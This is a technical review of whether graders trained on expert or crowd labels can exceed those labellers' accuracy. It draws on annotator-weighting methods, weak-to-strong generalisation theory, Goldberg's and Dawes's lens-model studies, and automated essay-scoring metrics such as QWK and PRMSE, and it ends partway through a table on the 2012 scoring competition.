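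Suppose the method has found that one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The best rater calls an argument valid and the other two call it invalid. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the argument is valid are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1, so the method sides with the best rater. Multiplying the odds assumes that the raters err independently given the right answer. If the two weaker raters learned the same mistake from the same teacher, the calculation counts one piece of evidence twice.

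The Dawid–Skene method needs several labels per item. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate the raters' accuracy while training the model, which works even with one label per item. For each annotator they learn a number β between 0 and 1, and they treat the annotator's labels as a mixture of the model's prediction and a random guess among K options:

probability of a label = β × (model's probability for that label) + (1 − β)/K

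Suppose there are two options and the model gives 95% to the one the annotator rejects. The annotator's label then had a probability of about 0.10 if β is 0.9, and 0.41 if β is 0.2. An annotator who often contradicts the pattern the model has found in other people's labels therefore ends up with a low β, and their labels have less influence on the model.

To test this on real data, Ghiasvand and colleagues combined labels from the crowd workers who agreed most and least with a reference standard. With one label per comment, REALM recognised personal attacks in Wikipedia comments with 92.4% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. On an emotion dataset labelled by trained raters of similar quality, REALM made almost no difference. A panel of qualified experts is probably more like the trained raters than the mixed crowd, so I expect smaller gains for expert graders.

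The methods also perform differently when most raters are bad. In one simulation, three annotators each answered every question, one with 90% accuracy and the other two with 10%. On a set of four-option questions, ordinary fine-tuning reached 44.9% accuracy and REALM reached 56.6%. The Dawid–Skene method reached 19.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the bad majority had shifted its estimated answers towards their own.

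Both methods assume that each item has one right label and that disagreement is error. Ghiasvand and colleagues say this explicitly, contrasting their aim with that of researchers who predict each annotator's label separately to preserve disagreement. On a contested question, weighting raters by estimated accuracy could discount members of a minority school merely because they hold a different theory.

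*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) considers what else can help when raters share misconceptions. The researchers trained language models on paragraphs about a fictional world, written by simulated experts. When each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts but erred independently, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly, because the experts agreed on the right answer more often than on any particular wrong one. The researchers argue that when experts share misconceptions, the training data should come from experts who write mostly about what they know. With enough such experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect even when each knew 10% of the facts or less. This suggests having specialists grade the essays in their own field. However, the experts seem to have erred independently in this experiment too, so it doesn't directly test whether specialisation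 overcomes a shared misconception.

### When a student outperforms its teacher

Most recent theory is about teachers that are themselves models. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a stronger student model trained on a weaker teacher's labels becomes more accurate than the teacher. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, find that this is more likely when the student approximates the teacher's posterior mean, a kind of average teacher. This result fits the account of averaging above.

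The gains can be large in theory. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a student's error can shrink at the best possible rate as data grow, even when its teacher's error doesn't shrink. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) identifies conditions under which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so that cutting the teacher's error tenfold cuts the student's a hundredfold. It also identifies conditions under which the student gains nothing. Both papers study simplified networks, and neither establishes how much a language model would gain from training on human experts' marks.

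The student's gain depends on the kind of error in the labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) summarises earlier theory as finding that a student inherits systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data lets it correct them. Li and Cai (2026) show in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that a student whose predictions depend linearly on its training labels inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In their example, two sets of teachers each have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

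For instance, a grader that receives anonymous essays can't learn a bias towards particular authors unless their style identifies them, but it can easily learn a bias towards polished prose. Li and Cai's proofs don't cover fine-tuning a whole language model. But a language model can represent most features of a text that an expert might overvalue, so this kind of filtering probably removes little of the experts' shared error.

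The length of training also matters. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analyse a small network that, given plenty of data, corrects some of its teacher's wrong labels early in training but can get worse if training continues. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) finds a similar early phase in language models trained by reinforcement learning. The model gets better even at wrongly labelled questions because what it learns from other questions carries over. The paper's method therefore replaces a label when a different answer has become steadily more common in the model's own attempts.

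Ghiasvand and colleagues saw the later decline in one of their simulations. When they trained five times as long, the score from ordinary fine-tuning on a set of science questions fell from 42.3% to 40.1% as the model memorised wrong labels. The Qwen grader of philosophical critiques had apparently not begun to decline after twelve passes through its training data, though some of its late improvement may have come from learning its main rater's pattern.

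### Bounding accuracy against an unseen truth

Li and Cai prove that disagreement among teachers never reveals an error that they all share, and that more unlabelled essays don't help. A developer therefore needs some correct labels to tell whether a grader is more accurate than the experts, though perhaps not many. Li and Cai show that the number of correct labels needed to weight several teachers depends on how many teachers there are and how they differ, not on the size of the student's representation.

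An earlier proof seems to need no correct labels. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, derive an upper limit on the annotators' average accuracy and a lower limit on the model's. If the model's lower limit is above the annotators' upper limit, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

How often annotators agree limits how accurate they can be on average. Two annotators agree at least as often as both are right. If one being right never makes the other less likely to be right, both are right at least as often as the product of their accuracies. Averaging over all pairs shows that the average accuracy can't exceed the square root of the average agreement. (This average includes each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves, which matters little in a large panel.) For example, if annotators agree 64% of the time, their average accuracy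 is at most 80%.

For the model, the lower limit on accuracy is its rate of agreement with the annotators' combined label, such as the majority vote. Some of that agreement may be on items where the combined label is wrong. The proof assumes that, on those items, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one. It therefore gives the right answer on them at least as often as it agrees with the wrong label, so its total accuracy is at least as high as its agreement rate.

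Xu, Walder and Xu applied the method to published results on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The best model agreed with the majority label on 91.9% of 10,000 items, while the estimated upper limit for the average annotator was 87.9%. They calculated 99.99% confidence that the model was more accurate, if the method's assumptions hold. On a smaller test of whether film reviews are positive or negative, the best model scored 97.1% against an estimated limit of 93.9%, but the confidence was only 62%. When sentiment had five grades instead of two, no model they listed reached the annotators' limit.

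They could check the assumptions only where they knew the answers. Ten people judged which colour or shape was most common in each of 100 generated images, and both assumptions held. But the models in this test had learned from other generated images, not from the annotators' answers. A learned grader imitates the annotators, so it is much more likely to repeat their mistakes.

The method can fail for such a grader. Suppose a large panel judges whether arguments are valid. On 70% of the arguments, each expert is right with probability 0.9. The other 30% contain a tempting fallacy, and each expert is right with probability 0.4. The average expert is then right 75% of the time. Two experts agree 73% of the time, which puts the upper limit on their accuracy at √0.73, or 85%. A grader that reproduces the panel's majority verdict always agrees with it, so the method certifies the grader as perfect.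 But the majority falls for the fallacy every time, so the grader is right about only 70% of the arguments, fewer than the average expert.

The assumption about the annotators holds in this example, but the one about the model fails, because the grader is wrong whenever the majority is. This failure does not show up in the agreement data. Xu, Walder and Xu recommend checking the assumptions on a small set of items with known answers, but no such set exists for contested questions.

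## Studies of experts and models of them, checked against outcomes

In some fields, the correct answer eventually becomes known. Borrowers repay or go bankrupt, students earn good or bad grades, and a fuller examination settles whether a patient is psychotic. Researchers can then check whether a model trained only on an expert's opinions is more accurate than the expert. Psychologists began to do this systematically in the 1960s, with models simple enough that anyone can see where an improvement comes from.

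### Fitting a model to a judge

Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), traces the method to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, later Vice-President of the United States, who wanted to know what goes on in the mind of a judge of corn. A researcher gives the expert a set of cases, each described by the same few numbers, or cues. For an applicant to graduate school, the cues might be a test score, undergraduate grades and a rating of the applicant's college. The expert rates every applicant, and the researcher then regresses the ratings on the cues, which gives each cue a weight:

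predicted rating = constant + w₁ × test score + w₂ × grades + w₃ × college rating

The equation, a model of the judge, then rates new applicants in the expert's place. (The older literature calls this use "bootstrapping", which is unrelated to the resampling technique of that name.) The regression uses no information about which applicants later did well, whereas an actuarial formula gets its weights by regressing outcomes on cues and so requires a record of outcomes.

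Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, explains why such an equation might be more accurate than the person it came from. Occasion noise can only make a clinician less accurate. With enough ratings, the regression averages most of this noise out of the weights, and the equation always gives the same score for the same inputs.

However, a weighted sum also loses some of what the expert knows. A clinician may have learned that a high score on one scale matters only when another score is low, and a weighted sum can't represent this. The model is more accurate than the expert only if this loss is smaller than the gain from weighting the scores the same way every time.

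### The lens model equation

In 1964, Tucker published an equation that separates the two effects. It belongs to a framework called the lens model, after the psychologist Egon Brunswik, which treats the judgment and the outcome as two functions of the same cues. The researcher runs two regressions on those cues, one to predict the judge's ratings and one to predict the outcomes. Five quantities follow:

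- rₐ is the judge's validity, the correlation between the ratings and the outcomes.
- Rₑ is the correlation between the outcomes and the best linear prediction of them from the cues. It measures how predictable the outcomes are.
- Rₛ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the best linear prediction of those ratings. It measures how closely the judge follows a fixed weighting.
- G is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It is high if the judge's weighting ranks the cases much as the best weighting would.
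- C is the correlation between the two sets of residuals, which are the parts of the ratings and outcomes that the regressions leave unexplained.

The lens model equation is

rₐ = G Rₑ Rₛ + C √(1 − Rₑ²) √(1 − Rₛ²)

To derive the equation, we put the ratings, the outcomes, their predicted parts and their residuals in standard units. Each rating is then Rₛ times its predicted part plus √(1 − Rₛ²) times its residual, and each outcome is Rₑ times its predicted part plus √(1 − Rₑ²) times its residual. The correlation between ratings and outcomes is the average of their product, which has four terms. Two of these multiply a residual by a predicted part, and they average to zero because regression residuals are uncorrelated with every weighted sum of the cues. The other two make up the equation.

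The model of the judge keeps the predicted part of the rating and discards the residual. Its validity is therefore G Rₑ, and Goldberg's comparison is a subtraction:

model's validity − judge's validity = G Rₑ (1 − Rₛ) − C √(1 − Rₑ²) √(1 − Rₛ²)

The first term is the gain from applying the judge's weights with perfect consistency. The second is the loss from discarding everything else in the judge's ratings. The model is more valid than the judge if the gain exceeds the loss. If the judge departs from the weighting only because of occasion noise, C is zero and the model is more valid whenever the weighting has any validity. If some of the departures come from insight, C is positive and the judge may be more valid.

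Rₛ is not quite the same as self-consistency, because a judge who follows a complicated rule exactly could give the same ratings next week and still have an Rₛ well below 1. Mistakes in the judge's weighting lower G and carry over to the model.

### Twenty-nine clinicians and 861 patients

Goldberg tested this on data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected. The cues were 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire about personality and symptoms. The 861 patients came from seven hospitals and clinics. Each patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, and 47% were psychotic. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists of varying experience saw only the scores and rated each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, placing a fixed share of the patients at each step.

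Meehl had chosen a task that should have been hard for a linear model, because clinicians believed that psychotic and neurotic patients differed in the pattern of their scores, which a weighted sum would miss.

The typical clinician's ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.28, and the typical model's at 0.31. (Bell-shaped ratings can correlate with an evenly split diagnosis at no more than about 0.80, so these figures are somewhat less dismal than they look.) Across all the patients, the average values were G = 0.68, Rₑ = 0.46, Rₛ = 0.77 and C = 0.08. The lens model equation then gives

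judge's validity = 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 + 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.24 + 0.05 = 0.29

The result differs slightly from 0.28 because multiplying averages over 29 people is not the same as averaging the products. The model's validity is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The model gained 0.07 from perfect consistency but lost 0.05 by discarding the residuals. The clinicians evidently saw something in the profiles that the weighted sum left out, though not quite enough to make up for their inconsistency.

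Of the 29 models, 25 (86%) were more valid than the clinicians they imitated, and three more were tied with them to two decimal places. The improvements were small, at most 0.07, and no clinician was ahead of their model by more than about 0.01.

Goldberg also tested each model on patients whose ratings he had not used to fit it. Models fitted to half of the cases were more accurate than the experts they imitated in 86% of comparisons. The figure was 79% for models fitted to a seventh of the cases and 72% for those fitted to a tenth, or 86 patients. The average improvement fell only from 0.03 to 0.02.

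The results were less uniform across hospitals. In the sample on which the clinicians were most accurate, which had 200 patients, all 29 models were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. In another sample, of 181 patients, the typical clinician's validity was 0.20 and the typical model's was 0.13. Goldberg marks that sample and two smaller ones as uncontaminated, which presumably means that the people who made the diagnoses hadn't used the MMPI scores. The typical model did better than the typical clinician in the two smaller samples. When the three are averaged, weighted by number of patients, the typical clinician's validity is higher by about 0.02 (calculated here from Goldberg's table). Three samples are too few to show that contamination explains the models' success elsewhere, but the overall result is less secure than it would appear from the 86% alone.

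### Why averaging did more than modelling

Goldberg also averaged the 29 clinicians' ratings of each patient. The average had a validity of 0.35, better than the typical model's 0.31. He then fitted a model to the averaged ratings, and its validity was 0.33, slightly worse than the average itself. Dawes's summary of the study omits the 0.35 and 0.33 figures. They are important for learned graders because developers often train a grader on the ratings of many experts.

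The lens model terms show why modelling helped the individual clinicians but not their average. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the rows above them.

| | Typical clinician | Average of all 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Validity of the ratings | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Validity of the model | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| G | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Rₛ | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Gain from perfect consistency | 0.07 | 0.04 |
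| Loss from discarding the residuals | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Averaging had already cancelled much of the clinicians' inconsistency, so the model had less of it to remove. C rose from 0.08 to 0.13, probably because the clinicians shared some valid insight that a weighted sum can't express, and cancelling their individual errors made it easier to detect. Goldberg's linear model of the average left that insight out, but a more flexible model might have kept it.

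Even so, 29 clinicians together did only a little better than one. Hogarth's formula for the validity of a finite panel implies that they agreed with each other far more than their accuracy justified. With 29 judges and an average correlation ρ between them,

0.35 = √29 × 0.28 / √(1 + 28ρ)

Squaring both sides gives 1 + 28ρ = 29 × (0.28/0.35)² ≈ 18.6, so ρ is about 0.63. Rounding in the published figures alone would allow anything from 0.59 to 0.67. The formula should fit these data well, because the fixed rating distribution gave every clinician's ratings the same spread.

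If the clinicians' ratings had been related only through the diagnosis, they would have correlated with each other at about 0.28², or 0.08. They correlated at roughly 0.6, so most of their agreement came from something other than the diagnosis. Some of it may have reflected real differences in severity that a two-way diagnosis ignores. Even so, an unlimited panel would have had a validity of 0.28/√0.63, or 0.35, which the 29 clinicians had already reached, so adding more clinicians would not have improved it.

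The profiles contained enough information for more accurate judgments. A regression of the diagnoses on the same 11 scores reached a validity of 0.46, and a simple formula that added three of the scores and subtracted two others reached 0.44. The clinicians as a group were therefore weighting the scores badly. Neither averaging nor modelling their judgments removed this shared error, as Cronbach and Gleser had warned in a 1965 passage that Goldberg quotes.

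In this study, the model of the averaged ratings most resembles a grader trained on a panel. By the same formula, its validity of 0.33 was about what an average of four clinicians would achieve, and the typical model of one clinician about matched an average of two. These clinician counts are rough because the validities are so close together. Either model would have been a better choice than a single clinician's opinion.

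Goldberg concluded that pooling experts' judgments may generally be more powerful than modelling the experts. But pooling requires every expert to judge every case, whereas modelling requires their judgments only to build the model. When experts' time is scarce, he suggested modelling either their average judgment or the clinician who agrees most closely with that average.

Modeling the right clinician would have worked even better. The best of the 29 models had a validity of 0.43, nearly as high as the regression on the diagnoses, although the clinician it modeled had reached only 0.36. But Goldberg found no reliable way to identify that clinician without the diagnoses. How closely clinicians followed a fixed weighting was unrelated to their accuracy. Agreement with the group was not a dependable guide either, because models of clinicians who agreed closely with the average did about as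 well as the average, while models of the dissenters did either much better or much worse.

### Random weights

Goldberg thought the models succeeded because they could extract the valid strategy from an expert's inconsistent behaviour. Dawes had given the same explanation in 1971, but he wrote "I was wrong" and withdrew it in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972).

He had realised that a model might beat its judge even if the judge's weights were worthless, because almost any consistent weighting might do so. To test this, he had an assistant replace the weights with random numbers. The assistant scaled each cue so that higher values should predict higher outcomes, then drew a weight for it from a normal distribution and took the absolute value. They built 10,000 such models for each of several tasks and compared their average validity with that of the judges and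 of the models of the judges. They also tried giving every cue the same weight.

| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
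| Faculty's later ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values of ellipses in a laboratory | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

On Goldberg's data, random weights did almost as well as the clinicians' own. In the three studies of students, random weights did at least as well as the judges' weights, and much better in two. The experts' weights had a clear advantage only in the laboratory, where people had learned to estimate the value of ellipses from their size, shape and greyness, with the right answer given after every attempt. Equal weights beat the models of the judges in all five cases.

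Weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to rank cases similarly. Suppose one rule gives the second of two cues twice the weight of the first, and another rule does the opposite. The two rules' scores still correlate at 0.80 if the cues are uncorrelated, and at 0.93 if the cues correlate with each other at 0.5. Dawes says the problem has a "flat maximum", meaning that anyone who chooses sensible cues and gets their signs right will come fairly close to the best available answer.

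Averaging all the random models gives a model with equal weights, so equal weights do better than random ones for the same reason that panels do better than individuals. In the studies of students, equal weights also did better than regression on the outcomes. The Illinois and Oregon studies of grades had only 90 students, too few to estimate weights for ten cues well. Dawes recommends at least 15 or 20 cases per cue.

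By 1979, Dawes had concluded that people, especially experts, are much better at selecting and coding information than at combining it. He cites Einhorn's 1972 study, in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each biopsy, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had recorded did predict survival.

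A learned grader that is more accurate than the expert it imitates may not have captured the expert's expertise, since a crude rule that used the right cues and gave each the correct sign might also have beaten the expert. Researchers who want to claim that the grader learned more than this should compare it with such a rule. In Goldberg's study, the clinicians' weights improved the result by only 0.01 compared with random ones. But experts still had to identify which scores to use and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction.

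### How large the gain is for real experts

Dawes knew of one published study in which models of experts failed to outperform the experts. In 1976, Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to identify which 30 of 60 firms had gone bankrupt within three years, using five financial ratios the officers had requested. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly on average, compared with 72% for the models of them, and 77% of the officers were more accurate than their own models.

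Goldberg replied in the same year. Many of the ratios had highly skewed distributions, so a few extreme firms could dominate a weighted sum. After he rescaled the ratios to remove the skew and refitted the models, 72% of the models beat their officers. Neither the officers nor their models did very well, since a single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly, and only nine of the 43 officers did better than that.

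Two later meta-analyses combine many more studies, and both suggest that models help novices much more than experts. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) covers 259 sets of average results from 78 papers that reported the lens model terms. The 2008 journal version counts 249, so its averages may differ slightly. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) covers 52 tasks from 35 studies. It excludes studies in which judges received feedback, because professionals rarely get any in their ordinary work. The table shows how much higher the models' validity was than the judges', with 95% confidence intervals where the researchers give them.

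| Judges | Karelaia and Hogarth | Kaufmann and Wittmann |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | 0.07 (0.01 to 0.13) |
| Novices | 0.11 | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.20) |
| Some training | 0.05 | no separate figure |
| Experts | 0.01 | 0.03 (−0.07 to 0.10) |

About three-quarters of Karelaia and Hogarth's results came from novices, mostly in laboratory experiments with a few artificial cues, and only 27 came from experts. Kaufmann and Wittmann's collection contains more professionals, including doctors, teachers and weather forecasters. But their interval for experts includes zero and overlaps the interval for novices, and they see no clear evidence that expertise makes a difference.

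The lens model terms suggest that a model improves less on an expert than on a novice, partly because experts are often responding to something real when they depart from their usual weighting. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, experts were slightly more consistent than novices, with an Rₛ of 0.83 compared with 0.79. The larger difference was in C, which averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. With these averages, Goldberg's formula implies that an expert's model would gain about 0.09 in accuracy from perfect consistency and lose about 0.06 from discarding the residuals. A novice's model would gain about 0.14 and lose about 0.01.

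A learned grader that can follow an argument might preserve much of this knowledge, unlike a weighted sum of a few cues. If so, these studies understate what a modern grader could gain, though none of them tested such a grader.

Kaufmann and Wittmann report that the models were ahead in 42 of the 52 tasks, though several of these differences, including those in four weather-forecasting tasks, are zero when rounded to two decimal places. Similar tasks could give opposite results. In one study, clinicians who estimated patients' IQs from their responses to Rorschach inkblots beat their models by 0.14 to 0.17, but in another study of the same kind of judgment, the models beat the clinicians by 0.05.

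*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) introduced corrections to the lens model terms for measurement error and other flaws in study design. When Kaufmann and Wittmann applied these corrections to the 31 studies with enough information, the models' average advantage rose from 0.07 to 0.23. The corrected figure estimates the advantage if judgments and outcomes were measured perfectly. A person who replaces an expert with an equation has to work with imperfect measurements, so 0.07 is the better guide to what they would gain, though for experts the best guess is probably 0.01 to 0.03.

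### Ready-made cues and known outcomes

In all the studies that Dawes reviewed, the model and the judge used the same numerical information. Goldberg's clinicians saw 11 scores and never met the patients. A clinician might notice things in an interview that no questionnaire records, and these studies didn't measure how much that would have helped.

In most of the studies Karelaia and Hogarth analyzed, the researchers gave the judges the values of the cues, and the models' average advantage was 0.10. In 40 cases, the judges had to work out the values, and often identify the cues, for themselves. In those cases the advantage was 0.05, and C was 0.13 instead of 0.03, apparently because the judges were using information that the researchers had left out of the models.

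A learned grader has a much harder task than Goldberg's equations did, because it has to extract features from the text, such as how well an essay answers the main objection, instead of being given scores for them. Dawes thought that selecting and coding information was exactly what experts do best. The older studies show that a machine can combine well-chosen features at least as well as the people who supplied them, but they contain no evidence that a machine can find those features.

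The researchers also knew the outcomes, most of which were facts about the world, such as a bankruptcy or a day's maximum temperature. Kaufmann and Wittmann found only four tasks in which the standard was somebody's opinion, such as a single physician's assessment of how severe a case was. The models' average advantage in those tasks was 0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.25, which is too wide to show whether models help when the standard is an opinion.

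The result for the loan officers depended on whether the ratios were rescaled. There are good statistical reasons to rescale skewed data, but to show that the rescaled models were more accurate, Goldberg needed the list of firms that had gone bankrupt as well as the officers' judgments.

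## Automated essay scoring: records from testing programmes

An essay-scoring system has to extract its cues from the text itself, and Ellis Page showed in the 1960s that a computer could do this. Such systems are useful to large testing programmes, many of which include at least one essay, as Zhang (2013) notes in *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*. Essays have no answer key, so developers fit the systems to human marks and then test them against more human marks.

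### From word counts to marks

Page distinguished the quality a reader cares about, which he called a "trin" (for intrinsic), from a measurable stand-in, a "prox" (for approximation). A computer of his day couldn't judge whether a student had chosen words well, but it could count how many of the student's words weren't on a list of common ones, and students with better diction probably use more of these less common words.

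Attali and Burstein describe in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* how developers turn proxies into marks. They typically take a few hundred essays on one question, have as many people as possible score them, and look for the proxies that best predict the human scores. The result is usually a weighted sum, like Goldberg's model of the judge, except that a computer measures the cues.

E-rater belongs to Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) for applicants to graduate school. Perelman (2020), a long-standing critic of machine marking, reports in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that e-rater's second version scored vocabulary by the rarity of the words and their average length in letters. It scored organisation and development by the number and length of units that roughly correspond to paragraphs.

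### The customary tests of agreement

Testing companies usually measure agreement between machine and human marks with quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK:

QWK = 1 − (average squared difference between an essay's two marks) / (average squared difference if we pair the marks at random)

Identical marks give a QWK of 1, and unrelated marks give about 0. Because the differences are squared, a disagreement of two points counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. Suppose a human gives four essays marks of 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a machine gives them 3, 3, 4 and 4. The average squared difference is 0.5. If we pair every human mark with every machine mark, the average is 1.5. The QWK is therefore 1 − 0.5/1.5, or about 0.67.

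The correlation between the same marks is 0.89. QWK is lower because the machine bunches its marks in the middle. Multiplying out the squares gives

QWK = r × 2s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²)

where r is the correlation, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of marks, and m₁ and m₂ are their means. The fraction equals 1 when the means and standard deviations match and is smaller otherwise. QWK is therefore a correlation with a penalty for differences in severity and spread.

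Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, list three widely used rules for accepting a system, all from a 2012 framework:

- Its QWK or correlation with human marks should be at least 0.70.
- Its QWK with a human should be less than 0.10 below the QWK between two humans.
- Its mean mark should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human mean.

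The figure of 0.70 was chosen because its square is 0.49, so a system that reaches it accounts for about half the variance in the marks. But part of that variance is noise from the markers, which no system should reproduce. If two markers correlate at 0.5, a perfect copy of the consensus score would correlate with either of them at only 0.71, and a system that reaches 0.70 has an equivalent panel size of 49. If the markers correlate at 0.9, the same 0.70 gives an equivalent panel size of about one eighth.

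The comparison with a second human helps, but it is lenient. A system that correlates with a marker at 0.71, when markers correlate with each other at 0.80, satisfies the first two rules but is worth less than half an expert. A grader beats one expert only when its correlation with a marker (r) exceeds the correlation between markers (ρ).

### Removing the markers' noise

ETS researchers have proposed a measure, the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), that corrects for noise in the human marks. It estimates how much better the machine predicts the "true" human score, meaning the consensus score, than we would by giving every essay the average mark.

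A sample of essays with two independent marks is enough to estimate the PRMSE. Suppose human marks have a variance of 1, the mean squared difference between two markers' scores for the same essay is 0.8, and the mean squared difference between the machine's score and a single marker's is 0.52.

1. The difference between two markers contains both markers' errors, so one marker's error variance is half of 0.8, or 0.4.
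2. The consensus scores have the remaining variance of the marks, 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.
3. The machine's squared difference from a marker includes that marker's error. Its squared error against the consensus is therefore 0.52 − 0.4 = 0.12.
4. Giving every essay the average mark would leave an error of 0.6. The machine reduces this to 0.12, so the PRMSE is 1 − 0.12/0.6 = 0.80.

With the best possible scaling, this machine's scores have a correlation of 0.69 and a QWK of 0.65 with a human marker's scores. The machine would fail the 0.70 rule on either measure, although its equivalent panel size is 2.7.

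Casabianca and colleagues also write PRMSE as the squared correlation with the consensus score, minus one penalty for a wrong mean and another for a wrong spread. When the mean and spread are right, both penalties are zero and PRMSE equals R, the quantity from which we calculated equivalent panel size. The right spread is narrower than the spread of human marks, because noise widens the latter. Stretching the example machine's scores to match the human spread would raise its QWK from 0.65 to 0.69 but lower its PRMSE from 0.80 to 0.64. A developer who tunes a system for QWK may therefore move its scores further from the consensus.

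Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, tested PRMSE in a simulation of 10,000 responses with known true scores. They simulated 200 markers in four groups, with correlations between markers ranging from 0.40 in the worst group to 0.80 in the best. They then used pairs of markers from each group to evaluate one system whose actual R² against the true scores was 0.80.

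The correlation between the system's scores and the average mark from a pair of markers was 0.69 for the worst markers and 0.86 for the best, as we would expect from the formulas for averaging. R² against the average marks ranged from 0.43 to 0.71, while PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82.

Subtracting the agreement between human markers from the system's agreement with them did not fix the problem, because the difference for the same system still varied from 0.05 to 0.30. When Loukina and colleagues assigned different systems to markers of different quality, this measure ranked some nearly perfect systems below mediocre ones, while PRMSE put the systems in the right order. A perfect grader can beat markers who correlate with each other at 0.8 by only 0.09, because its correlation with them can't exceed √0.8, or about 0.89. A grader that correlates with the consensus at 0.86 beats markers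 who correlate with each other at 0.4 by 0.14.

The simulated markers made only random errors, so the experiment tested closeness to the consensus, not validity. The method also needs a fair number of double-marked essays. With 100 essays and poor markers, some estimates were around 1.6, where a perfect grader scores 1. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 double-marked essays, or perhaps 500 if the markers' scores correlate above 0.65.

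Real systems can do very well by this standard on simple tasks. Casabianca and colleagues analysed a test of English for school pupils, in which one question asked them to describe a picture and was scored from 0 to 2. Two markers' scores correlated at 0.823 on 568 double-marked answers, and the machine's estimated correlation with the consensus score was 0.993. Its PRMSE was 0.986, which implies an equivalent panel size of 15. But if the markers' true correlation were 0.85, about two standard errors higher, PRMSE would be 0.95 and the equivalent panel size would be less than four. The machine is very good under either assumption, but the sample is too small to estimate its equivalent panel size precisely.

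The measures don't always agree. Casabianca and colleagues mention a question with a QWK of 0.86, almost no difference in means, and a PRMSE of only 0.25. I doubt these figures describe exactly the same marks, since a QWK of 0.86 with equal means implies a PRMSE of at least 0.43. A small double-marked sample or rounded scores could explain the difference.

### The 2012 competition

In April 2012, Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner presented the best-known comparison of machines with human markers. The Hewlett Foundation had sponsored a competition in which nine vendors' systems, including those of ETS and Pearson, marked essays that American states had already scored. The eight sets contained 22,029 essays, and the study analysed the 4,343 in the test sets. They concluded that the machines' scores were similar to the humans', and a university announced "virtually identical levels of accuracy" in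 a press release.

In *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (2024, first published in 2013), Perelman argues that the data don't support this. Five of the eight sets consisted of short answers averaging between 99 and 173 words, and markers scored four of these sets only on content, not writing. For one question, pupils had to name the obstacles that had prevented airships from docking at the Empire State Building, and the marking notes listed the acceptable answers. Perelman thinks he could write a program to mark such answers by counting key words.

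His main statistical objection is that the study compared humans with each other but machines with a "resolved" score, which usually combined two human marks. In four sets, the resolved score was the higher of the two marks when they differed. A machine could improve its agreement with that score by learning to give higher marks, but a human marker trying to match a colleague could not benefit in this way.

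Only one set, which asked for a traditional argumentative essay, allowed a direct comparison between the second marker and the machines. Its resolved score was the first marker's score alone, so both had the same target. For ideas, organisation and style, the second marker's QWK was 0.80 and the best machine's was 0.74. The second marker also outperformed all nine machines on grammar and punctuation.

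Perelman is right that the targets were unequal, but correcting for this does not put the humans ahead in every set. In three sets, the resolved score was essentially the sum of two marks. We can estimate how well a machine would have correlated with a single marker by multiplying its correlation with the sum by √((1 + ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two markers. The table applies this to the figures Perelman reproduces, using the median of the nine machines. The estimate for the last set is less certain because a third person re-marked some of the essays.

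| Essay set | Two humans with each other | Median machine with the resolved score | Median machine with one human (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
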